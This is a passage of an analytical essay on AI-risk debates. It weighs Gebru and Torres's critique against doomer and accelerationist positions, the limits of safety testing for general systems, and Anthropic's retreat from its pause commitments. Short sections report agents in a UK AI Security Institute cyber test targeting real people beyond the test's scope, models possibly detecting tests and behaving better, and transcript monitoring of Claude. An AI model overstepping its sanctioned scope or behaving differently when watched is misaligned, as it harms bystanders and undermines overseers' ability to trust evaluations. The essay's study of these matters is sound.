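Brennan also argues that the real disagreement over AI risk is factual. Anyone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct in thirty years will worry about AI, while anyone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

People don't need longtermism to rank AI above climate change as a threat to humanity's existence. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Suppose either catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people now alive and prevent V future lives. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (8 billion + V) lives from AI and 0.001 × (8 billion + V) from climate change. The loss from AI is a hundred times larger whatever V is, even if V is zero.

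V matters a great deal when the risk of extinction is compared with a harm that humanity would survive. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths if only living people count, far fewer than the 600,000 or so that malaria causes each year. If V is Bostrom's 10⁵², the same risk comes to 10⁴⁶ lives, vastly more than malaria takes. Brennan says that no significant number of people reshape their lives around tiny probabilities, and that philosophers treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve. Gebru, however, recalls an acquaintance who came back from an EA conference making this argument about a probability with a long string of zeros after the decimal point. Doomers who think extinction is likely don't need the argument, because 8 billion deaths are reason enough to act.

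The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, focuses more on what both camps leave out. He accepts that they sincerely believe they could affect the future of countless people, but he thinks they crowd out questions about whom AI systems include. He cites a *Washington Post* analysis of text from 15 million websites, used to train models at Google and Meta, and finds a strong American and British bias in the text's main sources. He also advises humility about the distant future, because development projects have often failed when outsiders imported solutions.

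Zuckerman's advice is a stronger argument against detailed plans for other galaxies than against a warning about the next ten years. His complaint about neglect is also reasonable, but people can neglect the same problem for opposite reasons. Andreessen lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he opposes, while a doomer may just think extinction is more urgent.

### What they want done now

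The two camps are furthest apart on policy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with inspectors watching even fairly small collections of advanced chips. Andreessen has written that slowing AI down will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

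*The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes Bender and Hanna, who say that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" ought to be building support for decarbonisation. Instead, Bender and Hanna see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models". That is a fair complaint about the companies, but Yudkowsky wants the dash to stop. The treaty he proposes would limit data centres' energy use more severely than most climate campaigners would ask for.

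The campaign for a halt now reaches well beyond the TESCREAL movements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Torres places within the bundle, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, whose *War Room* programme has campaigned against transhumanism for years.

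Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system in 2023, told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval for new models would be "disastrous", and, Axios reported, backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. These changes of position are good evidence for Torres's view, since Altman seems to have kept much the same vision of the future throughout.

Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. People who are building AGI are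 therefore funding both sides of a fight over regulation rather than over a halt.

By September 2026 the Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism. After several AI leaders called for slower development, an X account belonging to the Department of War's technology chief posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) links to the post, and *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) quotes it. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Another post, dated 16 September, reportedly declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", but the only source for that wording is *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper.

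According to Scribner, the under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". This sounds like Torres's critique, but Michael wants AI to go faster. Trump said that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. He is now the most powerful AI booster, and his administration's stated reason for backing AI is competition with China, which has nothing to do with posthumans.

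Grouping people by the laws they want produces different camps from Torres's. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, find that researchers in AI ethics and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right goals, already support many of the same policies. According to Brennan, Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On what to do about AI now, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

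The critics' best answer is that a ban which ends once AGI is safe is still part of a plan to build AGI. The dispute is like one between two groups of engineers over whether a new bridge is safe to open. Both groups want a bridge, and residents who never wanted one are right to point this out, especially if the council listens only to engineers. That is a good reason to let other people into the debate. But the residents should still vote with the engineers who want the bridge kept shut, and it would be odd to tell them that both groups are working on the same project. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share a hope for the distant future, but each is trying to stop what the other is doing now.

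### Torres's own alternative

People who reject AGI may still have to explain how they would reach the future they want. Brennan says that Torres has a utopia too, a vague one of humility, lower birth rates and "attunement to nature", with no account of how to get there. Brennan also asks how anyone could enforce a moratorium on AI without some threat of military force, which Torres condemns in Yudkowsky. This is probably the hardest of Brennan's objections for Torres to answer.

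Brennan goes too far, though, in accusing Torres of "a complete rejection of technological progress". The main evidence is a passage in which Torres wants humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", along with an article calling for an end to economic growth. Brennan replies that only half of children used to reach 15, that 96 per cent do now, and that premature babies depend on machines to live. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to halt all innovation, but Torres wrote "slow down or". Brennan allows that Torres may have meant something milder, such as avoiding unusually dangerous technologies, before arguing against the harsher reading.

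The accusation fits the other critics even less well. Gebru calls herself a technologist who is just trying to build things, and Bender and Hanna approve of spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine most closely.

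## Does the language of safety justify building general systems?

The radiology software that Bender and Hanna approve of has a stated job, so someone can check whether it does that job well. Gebru and Torres want all AI to be checkable in this way. They argue that nobody can show a system to be safe without saying what it is for. They also argue that companies use the danger of AGI as a reason to build it themselves. The first argument is about testing and the second is about legitimacy, so either could be right without the other.

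### Testing a system that has no defined job

Safety engineers check a product against the tasks and conditions it is meant for. According to the paper, as Jaiswal quotes it, "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what people should and shouldn't use a system for if it is meant to perform any task it is given.

Breast screening is a good example of a defined task. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, software assigned each scan to one or two readers and helped them spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

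The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The researchers planned to accept the AI as no worse only if they could rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the top of that interval is below 1.20. The result might not hold in another country or with other equipment, but a hospital elsewhere would know what to check.

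Galactica, a language model from Meta, had no such definition. Meta advertised it as able to "summarize academic papers, solve math problems" and more, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. During its three-day public demo, users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. Testers could have set a pass mark for summaries or algebra, but not for unspecified tasks.

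Agents can go wrong in more ways than models that only write text, because they also act on a computer. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models targeted real people online during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, which was meant to measure the agents' hacking skills. The agents apparently did no harm.

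Sampling explains much of the difference between the two cases. If testers try a system 300 times and it never misbehaves, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But that holds only for uses like the 300 they tried. The Swedish researchers could sample from the women the service was for, whereas nobody can sample from everything that people will ask a general agent to do. And with a billion users, even a tiny failure rate means a lot of failures.

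### What testers do instead

Evaluators have partly avoided this problem by asking whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, rather than whether it is fit for a particular job. A model that succeeds in a test clearly has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have found the right instructions, or the model may have detected signs of a test and behaved better than usual.

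The UK institute's own tests show the limits of a negative result. Nexairi Mentis summarises an April 2026 case study in which the institute found no confirmed instance of four models sabotaging safety research. Three months later, the institute's cyber test found a different kind of misconduct in newer models. The April finding may be sound, but it covered only four models and one kind of misconduct.

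Testing can also be dangerous. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in *Science* that governance should address the prospect of AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". Bengio takes the risk of extinction seriously, so doubts about testing aren't confined to people who dismiss that risk. He worries that a very capable agent could do damage during a test, whereas Gebru and Torres think testers of a general system have nothing definite to measure.

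Companies can catch some problems by monitoring their systems. After four other incidents during tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe. Such reviews are useful, but they find misconduct only after it has happened, and this one relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also required the makers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But these duties don't set a pass mark like the Swedish researchers' 20 per cent.

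A different reply is that general systems do valuable work that nobody planned for. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, the designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. A rule allowing only well-scoped systems might have prevented this. But the example also supports the critics, because specialised models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose the candidates, and the laboratory tests addressed the narrow question of whether a protein binds to a given target.

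Perhaps companies could build general models as long as each serious use got its own trial. That would suit medicine, where regulators already approve products one at a time, but it would do little about an agent that people can use for any task on the day it's released.

General systems may also crowd out narrower ones. Globaia describes Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, but the big models were poor at those languages. One company's story is weak evidence, but *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues more broadly for specific goals and a variety of approaches, basing its argument on good science rather than the history of eugenics.

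Gebru and Torres are right that no test could certify a general system for every use, but that doesn't mean nobody should build one. Employers can't test people for everything they might do either, so they rely on references, supervision, limited authority and the courts. Some of these safeguards carry over to AI, but a flaw in a model is present in every copy rather than confined to one person, as it is with a bad employee.

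How much the flaw matters depends on what the model can do. An untestable system is a nuisance, like Galactica, if AI is mostly hype, but it could be a catastrophe if the doomers are right about its abilities. The argument about testing is therefore strongest on the doomers' assumptions, which is awkward for those critics who think AI is mostly hype.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

The founders of AI companies who fear AGI have mostly given the same reason for building it. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Altman made this argument in his 2015 email to Musk about beating Google to AI. Anthropic also holds this view and has described its position as "a calculated bet". The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted Anthropic's passage to mock it, asking what could be safer than helping the US military kill people.

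Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the same belief less kindly. "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves," he wrote, as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He had also worked at OpenAI, where he thought staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Fortune (2026). He complained that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway.

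Torres thinks this reasoning flatters the people who use it. Many Rationalists and effective altruists pride themselves on their intelligence, Torres writes in Salon, and so conclude that they are the best people to build AGI. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. Gebru said something similar at the Truthdig event, that these people cast themselves as both the designers of a machine god and the guardians against one gone wrong. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

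The reasoning isn't silly, but it needs at least four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon even if this company doesn't.
2. It makes a real difference how careful the first builder is.
3. This company is more careful than its rivals and will stay so while competing with them.
4. By joining the race, the company doesn't speed it up, or make its rivals less careful, by enough to cancel the benefit.

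A company can satisfy the first three and still do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if a careless company builds AGI first and 20 per cent if a careful one does. If a new, careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first, its joining the race cuts the risk from 30 to 27.5 per cent. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and adds 3 percentage points, the risk becomes 30.5 per cent, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out. A false rumour about Anthropic reportedly hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, and effects like that could cancel the benefit.

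The companies also help to make the first premise true. Altman pointed to Google. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Each new company gave the next one more evidence that somebody would build AGI. Meta and DeepSeek are now pursuing it too, and the premise is much easier to believe than it was in 2015, partly because people acted on it.

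An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a further argument, that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. If that worked, Anthropic could do good without winning, because its rivals would become safer too. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies moving in the other direction, including military work by companies that once broadly prohibited it.

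### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic's promise to pause was the clearest sign that the third premise might hold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties developing stronger models to safety measures, and it used to commit the company to stop, alone if necessary, when those measures weren't ready. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a charge by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* says Anthropic's reason was that the world could be less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on.

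That is a fair application of the "someone will build it anyway" argument, but it also shows that the argument gives a company no reason to stop. However dangerous AI becomes, the company can nearly always point to a rival that would handle it worse. The commitment to pause provided a stopping point. Without it, outsiders need another reason to believe Anthropic will stay more careful than its competitors.

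In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Nate Soares, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Gebru and Torres make a similar accusation, though Soares and Tegmark both lead organisations in the movements that Gebru and Torres criticise.

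The range of people who signed is more impressive than the number of signatures, and they signed for incompatible reasons. Soares wants the race stopped, while Verdon, the founder of e/acc, wants AI to go faster. Globaia also notes that the head of CAIS has advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. However, the complaint about the pause commitments doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This might be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company, because the company in the lead is the most likely to build something lethal first.

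### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has asked for rules that would bind his own company. His calls for mandatory government vetting of new systems set him apart from the rest of the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July 2026 he was among more than 1,000 AI workers who asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also reports this request in his newsletter.

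Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Anthropic had already announced in October that six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports.

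A sincere believer in the "someone will build it anyway" argument ought to do roughly this, because a company that can't usefully stop alone should try to get everyone to stop together. But a proposal constrains Anthropic very little until it becomes law, whereas the old commitment applied at once. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* makes a similar complaint about an earlier post, in which Anthropic wrote that it would be good to "have the option" to pause. The evaluators are a more solid concession, because they are already in place and can publish findings that embarrass the company.

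### Sincere fear and convenient conclusions

Some critics suspect that companies use fear of AI to sell it. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this idea in 2024 by collecting what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about extinction. If fear sold AI, they should have been spreading it, but most played it down. Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos thought them "overhyped", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current Big Tech chief who said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence.

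Lovely's evidence counts against an industry-wide scheme but applies less to young companies. Microsoft could sell AI as office software, but OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 had to attract researchers and backers. Many of these people worried about extinction, so talking about it had some value. The pattern has also changed since 2024. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

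There is little reason to doubt that many people at Anthropic are afraid of AI. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was appalled by the reply, which seems unlikely to have been written as marketing.

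Sincere people can still reach conclusions that suit them, and AI companies select for this. People who feared AGI but decided to build it carefully could raise money and hire others who agreed, while those who decided not to build it didn't start companies. Employees who change their minds tend to leave, as Coxon did. So the people in charge will mostly believe that their company ought to exist, even if nobody has lied. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic went public, Daniela Amodei told the audience at Nasdaq that its "safety-first" culture set it apart. She may well have meant it, but it was also a good thing to tell investors.

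Gebru and Torres's complaint about accountability doesn't depend on anyone being insincere either. Globaia notes that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and that some said the work had left them "mentally scarred". Making the product safer for its users harmed the workers. At the Truthdig event, Gebru recalled that when Hinton was asked about her concerns on CNN, he called them minuscule compared with his. Hinton had left Google by then and had no company to protect, but he still ranked present harms far below extinction.

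Wording can shift blame as well. Dunton's article on the July test describes models that "went rogue", while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Willison's wording makes it much easier to see who should be held responsible. The safety framing makes such harms easier to overlook but doesn't cause them, since a company that never mentioned extinction could underpay the same workers and blame its software for the same mistakes.

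David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also thinks that Anthropic's talk of safety serves Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026 that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is partly plausible because a compulsory wait for everyone would help keep the current leaders in front. But the plan targets frontier companies, so it would burden Anthropic as well as its largest rivals.

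Sacks wants less regulation, while Gebru and Torres want companies to stop building general systems and be held accountable for the harm they already do. A fair law that let every company build AGI after a 90-day wait would address the concern about regulatory capture, but Gebru and Torres would still object just as strongly.
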